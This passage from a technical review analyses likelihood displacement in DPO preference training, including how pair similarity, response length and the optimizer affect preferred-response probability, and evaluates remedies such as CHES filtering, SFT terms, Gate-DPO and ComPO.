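Each of these falls is the largest drop that Razin and colleagues found between any two steps of a run, even if the token's probability had risen sharply beforehand or recovered afterwards. Their own definition of displacement instead compares the model before training with the model after it.

In OLMo-1B, with "Yes" preferred to "No", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.87 in the first five steps, so it must have started at 0.13 or below. It was 0.42 above its starting value by step 25 and 0.18 above by step 100. Although the probability dropped from 0.96 to 0.27, the model was still more likely to answer "Yes" at the end of the run than at the start.

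The largest fall in either table, from 0.99 to 0.00, occurred in runs that trained Llama-3-8B without SFT to prefer "Sure" over "Yes". The probability of "Sure" first rose by 0.88. By step 25 almost all the probability had moved to "certain" with a leading space, but by step 100 "Sure" was 0.99 above its starting value and had nearly all the probability.

The two tables cover 18 combinations of model, token pair and training method. In 15 of them, the preferred token was among the three tokens that gained the most probability at step 100 in most or all of the runs. The exceptions are "No" over "Never" in OLMo-1B, with both DPO and IPO after SFT, and "Yes" over "No" in Llama-3-8B with DPO after SFT. By the paper's definition, most of these combinations show no displacement at the end of training.

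The measure is still a reasonable test of the theory, because the theorems describe how the preferred token's probability changes at each moment and allow it to rise for a while and then fall. A drop in the middle of a run shows that training on a single pair can lower that probability, which is what Razin and colleagues wanted to establish. However, the size of the drop does not measure how much training damaged the final model.

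### Where the probability went

The gains for words of opposite meaning were also mostly temporary. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 on average in the first five steps, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most in all eight runs. By step 25, "no" and "No" with a leading space had gained 0.90 and 0.09, which left almost nothing for "Yes". In all 18 combinations, only the preferred word or other spellings of it had sizeable gains at step 100.

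The evidence that probability shifts to tokens with opposite meanings is weaker in the larger models with DPO after SFT. In Gemma-2B, "yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability at step 5 in two of ten runs, with an average gain of 0.004, and "Yeah" was among them in one run, with a gain of 0.13. In Llama-3-8B, "Maybe", "Never" and "No" were each among the top gainers in one of five runs, with gains between 0.11 and 0.23. Some variants give stronger results. Without SFT, training Gemma-2B to prefer "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" by 0.40 in seven of ten runs.

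A temporary shift can still do harm, because developers normally train on each pair once or a few times, not 100 times in a row, and might stop while the wrong answer is still gaining probability. But five steps on one prompt differ from five steps of ordinary training, in which each pair is a small part of a batch.

These runs also allow a rough check on whether the preferred response's probability falls further when the two responses are more similar. "No" and "Never" are close in meaning, as are "Sure" and "Yes", while "Yes" and "No" are opposites. In nine comparisons between a similar pair and the opposite pair, one for each combination of model and training method, the probability fell further for the similar pair in only five. With DPO alone, it did so in two of six.

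Similarity in meaning better predicted where the probability went. Razin and colleagues list tokens that gained probability and had a clearly different meaning for seven of the nine combinations with similar words, but for only two of the nine with opposites. This fits the geometry described earlier, since pushing the model away from "Never" can push it towards "Yes", while pushing it away from "No" mostly favours other ways of saying yes.

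This is only a rough check, because the theory concerns similarity between token unembeddings, not between meanings as people judge them. The paper calls the chosen pairs representative, but two pairs per model are too few to separate the effect of similarity from the effects of other differences between the words. The runs cannot test the CHES score, since it is zero for every pair of one-token responses.

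### Why the two single-token results differ

Yuan and colleagues found that the preferred label's probability rose in the single-token format, while Razin and colleagues found that the preferred token's probability fell in every model they trained on single tokens. Much of this disagreement comes from how the change was measured. Yuan and colleagues describe the trend over training, and by that measure the preferred token's probability also rose in most of the Persona runs.

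The choice of tokens may explain some of what remains unexplained. The preferred label can lose probability only if a third token gains it. The sentiment task has only two correct labels, "Positive" and "Negative", and if SFT put nearly all the probability on them, other tokens offered almost no competition. The Persona models had learned nine labels from one short pass of SFT, and other spellings of the preferred word could also take probability from it. In two of the three exceptional cases, "no" with a leading space took some or most of the lost probability, and in the third, "yes" with a leading space did.

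In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, even though "Yes" and "No" are as opposite in meaning as "Positive" and "Negative". The similarity of the two tokens is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for the different results.

The training also differed. GPT-2 was trained on many tweets with the same two labels, so other tweets with the same correct label could help raise the preferred label's probability. The Persona models were trained on one pair, repeated 100 times, using RMSProp, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows, but this division partly offsets the shrinkage. Some probabilities moved from near 0 to near 1 within a few steps, so the steps were larger than the first-order formulas assume.

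The theorem behind the single-token prediction for GPT-2 assumes that the hidden embeddings are frozen, in which case the inner product is negative from the first step. In the experiment, the probability of the preferred label rose as predicted, but the cosine became negative only after an initial decline.

### Pal's pairs with small edit distances

The idea that training on near-identical pairs lowers the probability of the preferred response goes back to *Smaug*, from Pal's group. They made pairs with a small edit distance by corrupting an intermediate result in worked solutions to mathematics problems. Their multiple-choice pairs, whose two answers differed more, served as the case with a large edit distance.

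On the mathematics pairs, DPO lowered the log-probability of the preferred responses and could also lower accuracy. According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024), Pal's group added a penalty to the DPO loss because of this possible drop in accuracy. A drop in accuracy matters more in practice than a lower log-probability, because the model gives more wrong answers. But it is weaker evidence about the effect of the similarity of the training pairs, since accuracy can fall for other reasons.

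Razin and colleagues agree that small edit distances can lead to displacement in controlled settings, but they found that edit distance predicted it poorly on general datasets.

The GPT-2 formats show why edit distance is too coarse a measure of similarity. In all four, the preferred and dispreferred responses differ by one word, so the edit distance is always 1, yet the preferred response's probability rose in one format and fell in others. Researchers often divide edit distance by the length of the text, which distinguishes the formats (1, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/9) but still ignores where the difference is. "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Lyon" differ only in the last word, so no shared words follow the difference. If the city came first, the edit distance would be the same, but every shared word would come after the difference, where the theorem predicts that probability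 falls.

Practitioners nevertheless adopted the original explanation. The developers of Bielik 11B v2, a Polish language model, tried five preference methods before choosing the modified loss from Pal's group. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) explains that DPO can make preferred responses less likely, "especially when the differences between response pairs are minimal".

Other researchers treat small differences between responses as an advantage. *DCRM* (2025) proposes a measure of pair quality that increases with the reward gap, which is how much better the preferred response is on the qualities a developer wants to teach. For a given gap, the score is higher when the two responses have a smaller edit distance and the reference model gives them more similar log-probabilities. The reasoning is that a pair with few irrelevant differences makes it clearer what the model should learn.

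This advice and the lesson from *Smaug* concern different outcomes, so they don't necessarily conflict. If a developer creates a pair by correcting one wrong number in a solution, the two responses differ only in the mistake the model should avoid. Training on that pair could teach the model to prefer the right number but also make the rest of the correct solution less likely. Whether the model improves overall depends on which effect is larger, so a developer would need to measure the accuracy of its answers as well as the probability of the preferred response.

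### From built pairs to ordinary ones

Some pairs in ordinary data differ in one place and then continue identically. For example, the two UltraFeedback responses about Dan and the coke, quoted earlier, both end with "out of the cooler". A developer who makes dispreferred answers by inserting errors into correct ones would create many such pairs. But when a model writes two long answers separately, they usually diverge early and don't return to the same wording, so the theorem about shared endings doesn't apply to them. Their gradients may still overlap because the answers have the same topic, style and vocabulary.

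The one-token runs also differ greatly from ordinary training, because a large fall in the probability of a one-word answer directly changes the model's output. In a response of several hundred tokens, the same fall in log-probability could come from a tiny drop at each position or from a large drop at one position that decides whether the answer is correct.

Researchers also can't use purpose-built pairs to measure how much of the average fall in the probability of preferred responses on an ordinary dataset comes from similar pairs. That depends on how common such pairs are and how strongly they affect the rest of the data. To measure it, researchers have to rank the pairs in an existing dataset by similarity, train on groups from different parts of the ranking, and compare how the probability of the preferred responses changes.

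## Measurements on ordinary preference datasets

In ordinary preference data, the two responses to a prompt usually share a topic but little exact wording. Researchers have measured how far the preferred response's probability falls during fine-tuning on such data, and one group has compared the drop between pairs with different similarity scores.

### How far preferred responses fall

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO to train GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) on 100 pairs from the Anthropic-HH dataset for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. They reported the average log-probability of whole responses.

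| Epoch | Preferred | Dispreferred | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The preferred responses lost 61.1 and the dispreferred ones 178.0. More than half of the preferred responses' drop came in the first 100 epochs. The table starts at epoch 1, not with the untrained model, so it omits any change during the first pass. That change was probably small, because DPO was still weighting every pair nearly equally at that stage, which means the margins had hardly moved.

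A thousand epochs is far more than developers use, but a fall of this size can also happen quickly. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 370 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests that a model should refuse. Each model was trained on pairs of responses it had generated itself. After one epoch, or about 12 training steps, the log-probability of the preferred responses had fallen by an average of 59.2 for Gemma and 48.1 for Llama. The Llama figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 22.1 over three runs. With IPO, the falls were 73.4 and 65.9.

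These runs used the highest learning rate that still reduced the loss. The data were also more uniform than a typical preference dataset, because both responses were refusals in most pairs. The Pythia run by Mouiche and Bahi, described earlier, is closer to ordinary practice. In that run, the log-probability of preferred responses fell by only 11.90, which was 45% of the drop for dispreferred responses, compared with 34% in GPT-2 Medium.

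The fall also appears on pairs held out of training. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B for one epoch on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries, and tracked the log-probabilities of held-out summaries. Under DPO, both the preferred and dispreferred summaries tended to lose probability. The paper shows the sizes of these drops only as curves.

Both models were already instruction-tuned, but Yuan and colleagues did not run SFT on the summaries first. Sasaki and Sato also started DPO directly from the released GPT-2 model. The probability of preferred responses can therefore fall without prior SFT on those responses, although Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues saw little trend without an SFT stage.

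Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B for one epoch on UltraFeedback and Capybara. The average log-probability of held-out preferred responses fell under DPO, even though some responses became more likely. On UltraFeedback, the held-out preferred responses had a perplexity of 18.996 after DPO and 4.475 after training with a modified loss that slightly weakens the push against the dispreferred response. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so these values correspond to probabilities of about 0.05 and 0.22 per token.

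The large gap between the two models doesn't show how much DPO lowered the probability of preferred responses, because Yang and colleagues don't report the perplexity of the SFT model from which both started. If that perplexity was 5, nearly all of the gap comes from DPO lowering the probability, but if it was 15, most of the gap comes from the modified loss raising it.

Similarity within a held-out pair cannot have directly lowered the preferred response's probability, because the model never trained on either response. That probability can only have changed through updates on other prompts. Similar pairs in the training data may have caused falls that carried over to the held-out prompts.

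### Whole responses and single tokens

Log-probabilities of whole responses cannot be converted to perplexities, or the reverse, without the lengths of the responses, because the log-probability is a sum over tokens and perplexity comes from an average. A fall of 60 in log-probability is 2 per token in a response of 30 tokens and 0.2 per token in a response of 300. The perplexities of 18.996 and 4.475 differ by about 1.45 in log-probability per token, or about 289 over a response of 200 tokens.

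Even with known lengths, the two averages can move in opposite directions. Suppose a dataset has two preferred responses, one of 10 tokens and one of 200.

| Response | Change in the whole response | Change per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | +5 | +0.5 |
| 200 tokens | −20 | −0.1 |
| Average | −7.5 | +0.2 |

This dataset shows likelihood displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition, but the average change per token is positive. Long responses dominate the average used in that definition but have no extra weight in the per-token average.

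A few very unlikely responses can dominate an average perplexity. For example, nine responses with a perplexity of 4 and one with a perplexity of 154 average to 19. Yang and colleagues do not explain how they combined their responses, so their figure for DPO might describe most of the test set or mainly a small part of it.

The same difference in units affects comparisons between training methods. Yuan and colleagues plot log-probability per token for SimPO and IPO, but log-probability of the whole response for DPO and the other methods. The curves for preferred responses fall with DPO, SimPO and IPO, but comparing their heights doesn't show which of the three lowers the probability of preferred responses most.

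### What the gradients predict at the start of training

Yang and colleagues also computed the gradients of both responses in each held-out UltraFeedback pair, using Llama-3-8B after SFT and before DPO. The inner product of the two gradients was positive in 71.4% of the pairs, which they take as a sign that preferred and dispreferred responses are generally similar. A positive inner product is not enough to lower the preferred response's probability, but their figures imply a rough upper limit on how many pairs could do so.

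In the other 28.6% of pairs, the inner product was zero or negative, so a DPO step on the pair alone would raise the preferred response's probability. In 18.3%, the inner product was at least as large as the dispreferred gradient's squared norm, and by the first-order formulas the preferred response's probability does not fall in those pairs either. These two groups cannot overlap and together make up 46.9% of the pairs, so a first step on a pair alone could lower the preferred response's probability in at most 53.1% of cases. The true share is smaller if the preferred gradient's norm is large enough in some of the remaining pairs.

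The 18.3% comes from the main text, where the inner product minus the squared norm is negative for 81.7% of pairs. The appendix says this difference is positive for the same 81.7%. That must be an error, because the difference can be positive only when the inner product is positive, which is true of only 71.4% of pairs.

The averages give a similar impression. Based on the paper's figures, the average inner product is at most about 18% of the average squared norm of the dispreferred gradient. With values like these, the preferred response's probability would fall only if the preferred gradient were less than about 43% as long as the dispreferred one. Yuan and colleagues report that the dispreferred gradient is often longer, which is a much weaker claim. A few pairs with very long gradients could also dominate the averages.

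These figures describe only the first training step. As DPO lowers the probability of the dispreferred response, the norm of that response's gradient tends to grow, and more pairs may then meet the condition under which the preferred response's probability falls. Yuan and colleagues tracked the cosine similarity of the two responses' gradients during training on TL;DR, which captures part of this change but not the ratio of the norms.

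Sasaki and Sato's results suggest much greater overlap. Using UltraFeedback, they measured the difference between the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses in five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In every model, more than 90% of the entries in this difference were near zero, compared with 4% to 20% of the entries in the preferred response's gradient alone. They attribute the contrast to tokens that the two responses share, whose gradients cancel.

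Cancellation is unlikely to be the whole reason, because it would require the two gradients to be almost equal at most parameters, and Yang and colleagues found only modest inner products. Part of the contrast may come from scaling. Sasaki and Sato multiply the difference by DPO's constant $\beta$ but leave the preferred response's own gradient unscaled. With $\beta = 0.1$, every entry in the difference would be ten times smaller, so more entries would fall below a fixed threshold even without cancellation. Each percentage also describes a single representative pair.

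### Ranking pairs by the CHES score

Razin and colleagues tested whether pairs with more similar responses produce larger falls in the probability of the preferred response. They used OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with a random sample of 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and the 9,691 pairs in AlpacaFarm for which people had chosen the better response. After dropping pairs with very long prompts or empty text, they computed each pair's CHES score, which compares the summed hidden embeddings of the two responses.

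They then took five subsets of 512 pairs each: the lowest-scoring pairs, the highest-scoring pairs, and three groups centred on the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset for one epoch of DPO and measured how the average log-probability of that subset's preferred responses changed. They repeated each run three times.

On UltraFeedback, the order of the subsets matched the prediction in every model. The higher a subset's CHES scores, the lower the probability of its preferred responses after training, relative to the starting probability. Training on the highest-scoring pairs caused what Razin and colleagues call severe displacement, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs made preferred responses more likely. Five subsets can come in 120 orders, so a perfect match in several models is unlikely to be chance. Razin and colleagues report similar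 results on AlpacaFarm, with both DPO and IPO, and at learning rates five times higher and half as high. As in the TL;DR study, they show the sizes of the changes only as points on plots.

They ran the same test with two other measures of similarity. One was edit distance divided by length, as Pal's group proposed. The other was the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings, which the model computes after reading each full response. Neither measure predicted the falls. In almost every subset chosen with these measures, preferred responses became more likely on average, and the few falls were small.

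Edit distance may have failed for at least two reasons. Answers that different models wrote separately tend to differ in most of their words, so edit distance may barely distinguish one pair from another. Edit distance does pick out near-duplicates, but their gradients are nearly equal, so a short run on them changes the model very little. The result therefore does not conflict with the theorem about shared endings or with the falls that Pal's group found on corrupted mathematics solutions. But it does mean that counting shared words is a poor way to find the pairs that lower the probability of preferred responses in a general dataset.

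If edit distance is unrelated to the fall in probability, the five edit-distance subsets are roughly a fair sample of UltraFeedback. Their preferred responses mostly gained probability, so a typical part of the dataset showed no displacement in these runs. Yang and colleagues, who trained on the full dataset at a learning rate six times higher, found that preferred responses lost probability on average. The ranking test therefore identifies pairs that cause a fall when training on a subset at the lower learning rate, where most other pairs do not. It does not establish that the same pairs cause most of the fall in a full run, where preferred responses from other parts of the ranking may also lose probability.

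The test also trained a separate model on each subset of 512 pairs, so it does not measure how much the high-scoring pairs contribute when a model trains on the full dataset. If high-scoring pairs lower the probability of each other's preferred responses, that probability will fall more when a model trains only on such pairs than when the same pairs are part of a mixed dataset.

### Similarity or length

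Razin and colleagues print examples from the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring pairs in UltraFeedback for each model. The clearest difference between the two groups is length, and the highest-scoring pairs are not near-duplicates. The last column of the table uses the earlier simplified formula, in which every two hidden embeddings have the same inner product $a$, and does not account for the experiment's limit of 512 tokens per input.

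| CHES score | Model | Prompt | Preferred tokens | Dispreferred tokens | Score from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten | Gemma-2B | Tutorial for a fishtail braid | 268 | 564 | 79,000$a$ |
| Top ten | Llama-3-8B | Price of two birdhouses | 210 | 425 | 45,000$a$ |
| Bottom ten | OLMo-1B | Airplane seating chart | 483 | 93 | −188,000$a$ |
| Bottom ten | Llama-3-8B | Recipe for crab bisque | 508 | 16 | −250,000$a$ |

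Ranking these four pairs by length alone would put them at the correct ends. In the birdhouse pair, the preferred response works out the price correctly, and the dispreferred one sets up proportions that don't help solve the problem. In the crab bisque pair, the preferred response is a full recipe, and the dispreferred one is just a bracketed title and a confidence rating. The most obvious feature of both pairs is that one response is much longer, though a person might call the birdhouse answers more similar than the bisque answers.

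Differences in length could produce the observed order even if the two responses in a pair are not especially similar. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.01. In the birdhouse pair, the preferred response then loses 2.1 and the dispreferred one 4.25, so the margin grows by 2.15 and the DPO loss falls. In the bisque pair, the margin grows if every token instead gains 0.01, because the preferred response gains 5.08 and the dispreferred one only 0.16. A model trained only on pairs with longer dispreferred responses can therefore reduce its loss by making text in general less likely, and one trained only on pairs with longer preferred responses can do so by making text in general more likely.

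This account partly overlaps with the similarity explanation. Lowering the probability of the dispreferred response still lowers that of the preferred one through spillover, because hidden embeddings tend to point in similar directions. But the spillover would come from what almost all responses have in common, so replacing the dispreferred response with an equally long answer to a different question might have nearly the same effect. Choosing pairs with more distinct content would then not address the cause.

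Razin and colleagues added to the problem by measuring the fall as a change in whole-response log-probability, which grows with the number of tokens. A rise of 0.02 per token adds about 10 to the 508-token recipe but about 4 to the 210-token birdhouse answer. The rises in the lowest-scoring subset may therefore look large partly because its preferred responses are long.

Neither of the two comparison measures tests whether length is the main cause of the falls. Edit distance divided by length removes most of the information about length, and the last hidden embedding comes from a single position. One would expect both measures to fail if length were the main cause, but also if the CHES score captured a real similarity that they miss. A more direct test would rank pairs by the difference in length between the two responses, $L_l - L_w$, which Razin and colleagues did not include among their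 comparison measures. If that ranking predicted the falls as well as CHES does, the hidden embeddings would add little.

A stricter test would check whether pairs with higher CHES scores still show larger falls when compared only with pairs whose responses have nearly equal lengths. Another option is to repeat the ranking with the length-normalized score, which Razin and colleagues used to filter safety data but not for the original ranking.

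### Short runs and small models

Each run in the ranking test had only 16 training steps of 32 pairs each. Such short runs suit a test of scores computed from the initial model, but they are weaker evidence about training that lasts several epochs, because the pairs that influence the model most can change as it trains.

Sasaki and Sato's measurements suggest how quickly this can happen. They trained two larger models on 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs and added up the weight DPO gave each pair during training. This sum is highest for pairs that the model is slow to separate. They then recorded the share of all the weight that went to the tenth of pairs with the highest sums.

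| Model | After epoch 1 | After epoch 2 | After epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.75% | 41.82% | 52.48% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 11.23% | 39.92% | 43.77% |

If the weight were divided equally, the top tenth of pairs would receive 10% of it. Their share was close to that after one epoch but had reached around half by the third. If the slow pairs are near-duplicates, whose margins are hard to widen, they could become an important cause of falls in the probability of preferred responses during longer training, even though edit distance predicted nothing after a single epoch. This is a guess, because Sasaki and Sato do not report what the slow pairs have in common.

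The models are also small by current standards. The largest in the ranking test has 8 billion parameters, and the largest in any measurement in this section has 9 billion. Tajwar and colleagues argued that a larger model can more easily raise the probability of one response while lowering that of a similar one. In the ranking test, the predicted order held at 1, 2 and 8 billion parameters, which is some evidence that the pattern continues in larger models. But the order of the subsets doesn't show whether the falls in probability get smaller as models get larger.

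### Later work on identifying similar pairs

Later researchers have cited the CHES results without always adopting the score. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* notes that CHES successfully identifies problematic pairs, but uses a simpler rule to select its own, counting a pair as noisy if the reference model gives the two responses similar likelihoods. The paper covers newer models, including Qwen3 and Gemma-3, and reports changes in likelihood for individual pairs. It presents these changes as evidence that its training method reduces displacement, which is a different claim from CHES predicting where displacement occurs.

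The two selection rules can give very different results. Suppose a model gives each token an average log-probability of −0.5. The birdhouse responses, with 210 and 425 tokens, then have log-probabilities of −105 and −212.5. These are so far apart that the likelihood rule would not count the pair as noisy, although the pair's CHES score for Llama-3-8B is among the ten highest. Two unrelated answers of 210 tokens each would have equal likelihoods and would count as noisy. Selecting by whole-response likelihood tends to pick pairs of similar length, while the raw CHES score favours pairs with a longer dispreferred response, so good results with one rule are weak evidence for the other.

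## Experiments that remove similar pairs or weaken their effect

Removing similar pairs from the training data, or weakening the spillover between their responses, is a stronger test of the similarity explanation than ranking pairs by CHES score, but only if the intervention changes little besides similarity. Most published interventions change several things at once.

### Training models to refuse unsafe requests

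Razin and colleagues tested removing similar pairs in a setting where displacement does visible damage. They tried to make two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often, though both already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to each of 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, and a second model judged whether each response was a refusal. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and if both responses were refusals or both were non-refusals, a reward model chose between them. The researchers trained each model with DPO on 85% of its own pairs and kept the rest for testing.

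In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. One prompt asked how a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency. Gemma's preferred response declined to give a detailed outline, and its dispreferred response declined to give guidance. After DPO, Gemma answered the same prompt with a list of steps.

This was part of a general decline in refusal rates, which fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama on the training prompts, with similar drops on the test prompts. Choosing at random between two responses of the same kind gave similar results, so the reward model's choices did not cause the decline. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness did not cause it either, because the training data did not reward helpfulness.

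Razin and colleagues compare these pairs to "No" and "Never", where lowering the probability of one refusal also lowers that of the other and raises that of compliant answers. To check this, they trained the models separately on the pairs with two refusals and on the pairs with two non-refusals. In both cases, the preferred responses lost probability and the refusal rates dropped.

The result for two refusals fits the explanation, but the result for two non-refusals is harder to explain this way. If training lowered the probability of both compliant answers in a pair, we might expect refusals to become more common, yet they became rarer. The probability may have moved to other compliant answers, or almost any further training on such prompts may make refusals less common. Razin and colleagues cite earlier work in which SFT on harmless-looking data made models less safe. If further training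 does have this effect, some of the drop in refusals after training on two refusals may also have little to do with similarity.

### Filtering the refusal data

Razin and colleagues then tried three remedies. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. The second kept all the pairs and added an SFT term on the preferred response, which relaxes the condition for that response to become more likely. The third replaced the pairs with human-labelled ones from SORRY-Bench, each of which contrasts a refusal with a non-refusal. A range of models wrote these responses.

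The table shows the average change in the preferred responses' log-probability. The numbers of pairs and updates follow from the dataset size, the batch size of 32 and the single training epoch.

| Training | Pairs | Updates | Learning rate | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | About 370 | About 12 | 0.000005 | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with an SFT term | About 370 | About 12 | 0.000005 | +20.2 | +28.6 |
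| DPO on human-labelled pairs | About 370 | About 12 | 0.000001 | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5% | About 18 | 1 | 0.000005 | −45.7 | −27.7 |

All three remedies prevented the drop in refusal rates. Razin and colleagues show the new rates only in a bar chart. They report that filtering raised refusals more than the SFT term did, even though they had tuned the weight of that term for the highest refusal rate on the training prompts.

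Filtering did not stop displacement, however. The average log-probability of preferred responses still fell 77% as much as in the full run for Gemma and 58% as much for Llama, after about a twelfth as many updates. With IPO instead of DPO, it fell by 45.9 for Gemma and 29.2 for Llama after filtering. The paper does not specify whether these averages cover the 18 or so remaining pairs or the whole original training set.

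The optimizer makes a fall as large as 45.7 possible in a single update. RMSProp's running average of recent gradient sizes starts at zero, so with PyTorch's default settings, the first update moves almost every parameter by ten times the learning rate, however small its gradient is. The learning rate was also 50 times the one in the CHES ranking test, where training on low-scoring pairs made preferred responses more likely. Large updates tend to lower log-probabilities, which may be why the two experiments' results conflict.

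The preferred response's log-probability did not predict refusals well. Filtering produced more refusals than the SFT term, even though the log-probability fell by 28 or more with filtering and rose by 20 or more with the SFT term. This is probably because a model can refuse in many ways, so one particular refusal can become less likely while refusals as a group become more likely, which is a benign form of displacement. Filtering therefore seems to have affected which responses gained probability more than whether the preferred response lost it.

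It is also unclear whether the filter worked by removing similarity. It mostly removed pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals, because these tended to have higher similarity scores than pairs with one of each. Such pairs contain almost no information about whether to refuse, and a developer could discard them using the refusal labels, without computing hidden embeddings. An experiment could separate the two effects by using only pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, and comparing training on the more similar half with training on the less similar half.

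The number of updates is also a problem, because a model updated once has less opportunity to go wrong than one updated twelve times. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, or about 55 pairs and two updates. Beyond that, refusal rates fell again, but each larger subset added updates as well as higher-scoring pairs.

The run on pairs with two non-refusals makes it less likely that the filtered run avoided a drop in refusal rates only because it was short. Those pairs made up less than 30% of the data, so one epoch took at most four updates, and refusal rates still fell. It would have been easy to test this directly by training on 18 random pairs, about 13 of which would contain two refusals, or by repeating the filtered pairs for twelve updates.

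The human-labelled pairs don't isolate the effect of similarity either. They came from other models and always contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal, and training on them used a learning rate five times lower. Any of these differences could have helped raise the probability of the preferred responses.

### Losses that support the preferred response

Filtering discards most of the data, so other groups have changed the loss instead. Razin and colleagues group DPOP, the penalized loss from Pal and colleagues, with the losses that add an SFT term. In their refusal experiment, adding an SFT term reversed the fall in the preferred response's log-probability and prevented the drop in refusals.

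Adding a term to the loss that raises the preferred response's probability can counteract the fall, but this gives little evidence about its cause. The term has this effect whether the fall came from a similar dispreferred response, from other pairs in the batch or from long training steps.

Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, instead weakens the push against unlikely dispreferred responses. The gate described earlier depends on the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. A second version uses their tenth percentile, so a few very unlikely tokens are enough to partly close the gate. At the default settings, this version's gate never drops below 0.44, so at least 44% of the downward push remains.

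The gate also indirectly strengthens the upward push on the preferred response's probability. DPO's steps shrink as the margin grows, and the gated loss adds only part of the drop in the dispreferred response's probability to the margin, so the steps stay larger for longer.

Mouiche and Bahi compared Gate-DPO with several alternatives on Pythia-410M, using 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. The table shows changes relative to the SFT model. "Extended SFT", proposed by Ren and Sutherland, runs SFT on both responses before DPO. DPO-Shift, from Yang and colleagues, modifies the loss to slightly weaken the downward push. Cal-DPO adds a term that ties each response's reward to a fixed target.

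| Method | Margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, tenth percentile | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Gate-DPO turned a fall of 11.90 into a small rise. The models' answers also seem to have improved. Mouiche and Bahi report that the gated versions did consistently better across 32 combinations of judge, model, loss and gate.

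IPO achieved most of the same improvement without a gate. Like DPO, it applies equally strong updates to both responses, but it stops widening the margin at a fixed target. It ended with the same margin as the first version of Gate-DPO, and the log-probability of its preferred responses fell by only 0.95. By this comparison, limiting the margin is enough to get about 84% of the gain in preferred log-probability. But other factors must also matter, because DPO after extended SFT reached nearly the same margin and the log-probability of its preferred responses fell by 12.20.

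Under plain DPO, the unrelated responses lost 27.55, slightly more than the dispreferred responses (26.35) and more than twice as much as the preferred ones. The gate removed nearly all of the unrelated responses' loss. If it had worked mainly by weakening spillover between similar responses, we would expect the unrelated ones to have lost much less under plain DPO. The comparison is rough, because training does not directly raise the probability of unrelated responses, and they may also differ in length and starting probability. Still, the gate appears to have prevented a fall that affected almost every response.

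The gate in Gate-DPO depends only on the dispreferred response's own probability, not on how similar the two responses are. Two pairs with equally unlikely dispreferred responses therefore get the same gate, even if the responses in one pair are nearly identical and those in the other have nothing in common. Learning about similarity from Gate-DPO would require comparing the recovery for similar and dissimilar pairs.

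### Normalized gradients, masks and comparisons

Yuan and colleagues propose two methods that follow more directly from the theory. The first is the normalized step described earlier, which corrects for a dispreferred response with a large gradient but does not change the cosine similarity. The second masks tokens so that the loss covers only those that matter for the preference.

Masking is closer to a test of similarity. In the pair about Paris and Lyon, a suitable mask would keep the two city names in the loss and drop the shared ending, "as most people know". If that ending causes the preferred response's probability to fall, masking it should stop the fall, and masking an equally long ending that the responses do not share should help less.

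ComPO (Comparison-based Preference Optimization) trains on similar pairs without computing the gradient of a preference loss on them. It appeared in a NeurIPS 2025 paper and, in expanded form, in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*. The method uses DPO or a similar loss only on pairs whose two responses have clearly different likelihoods under the reference model. For the remaining low-margin pairs, it makes small random changes to the model and checks whether each change raises the preferred response's likelihood and lowers the dispreferred one's. It combines these yes-or-no results to estimate a direction that does both, then moves the model that way. ComPO keeps the low-margin pairs instead of filtering them out because a pair that is unsafe to train on with DPO may still contain useful information.

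The earlier geometry explains why ComPO can work where DPO fails. To first order, a small random change $z$ passes the check if $g_w\cdot z>0$ and $g_l\cdot z<0$. If all directions are equally likely, the share that pass equals the angle between the two gradients divided by 360 degrees. In the earlier example where both responses' probabilities fell, the cosine similarity was 5/6, so the angle is about 34 degrees and about 9% of random changes pass. At a cosine similarity of 0.99, only about 2% pass. Greater similarity therefore makes useful directions rarer for ComPO, but does not by itself lower the preferred response's probability.

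For a single pair, the average of the changes that pass points along

$$\frac{g_w}{\lVert g_w\rVert}-\frac{g_l}{\lVert g_l\rVert},$$

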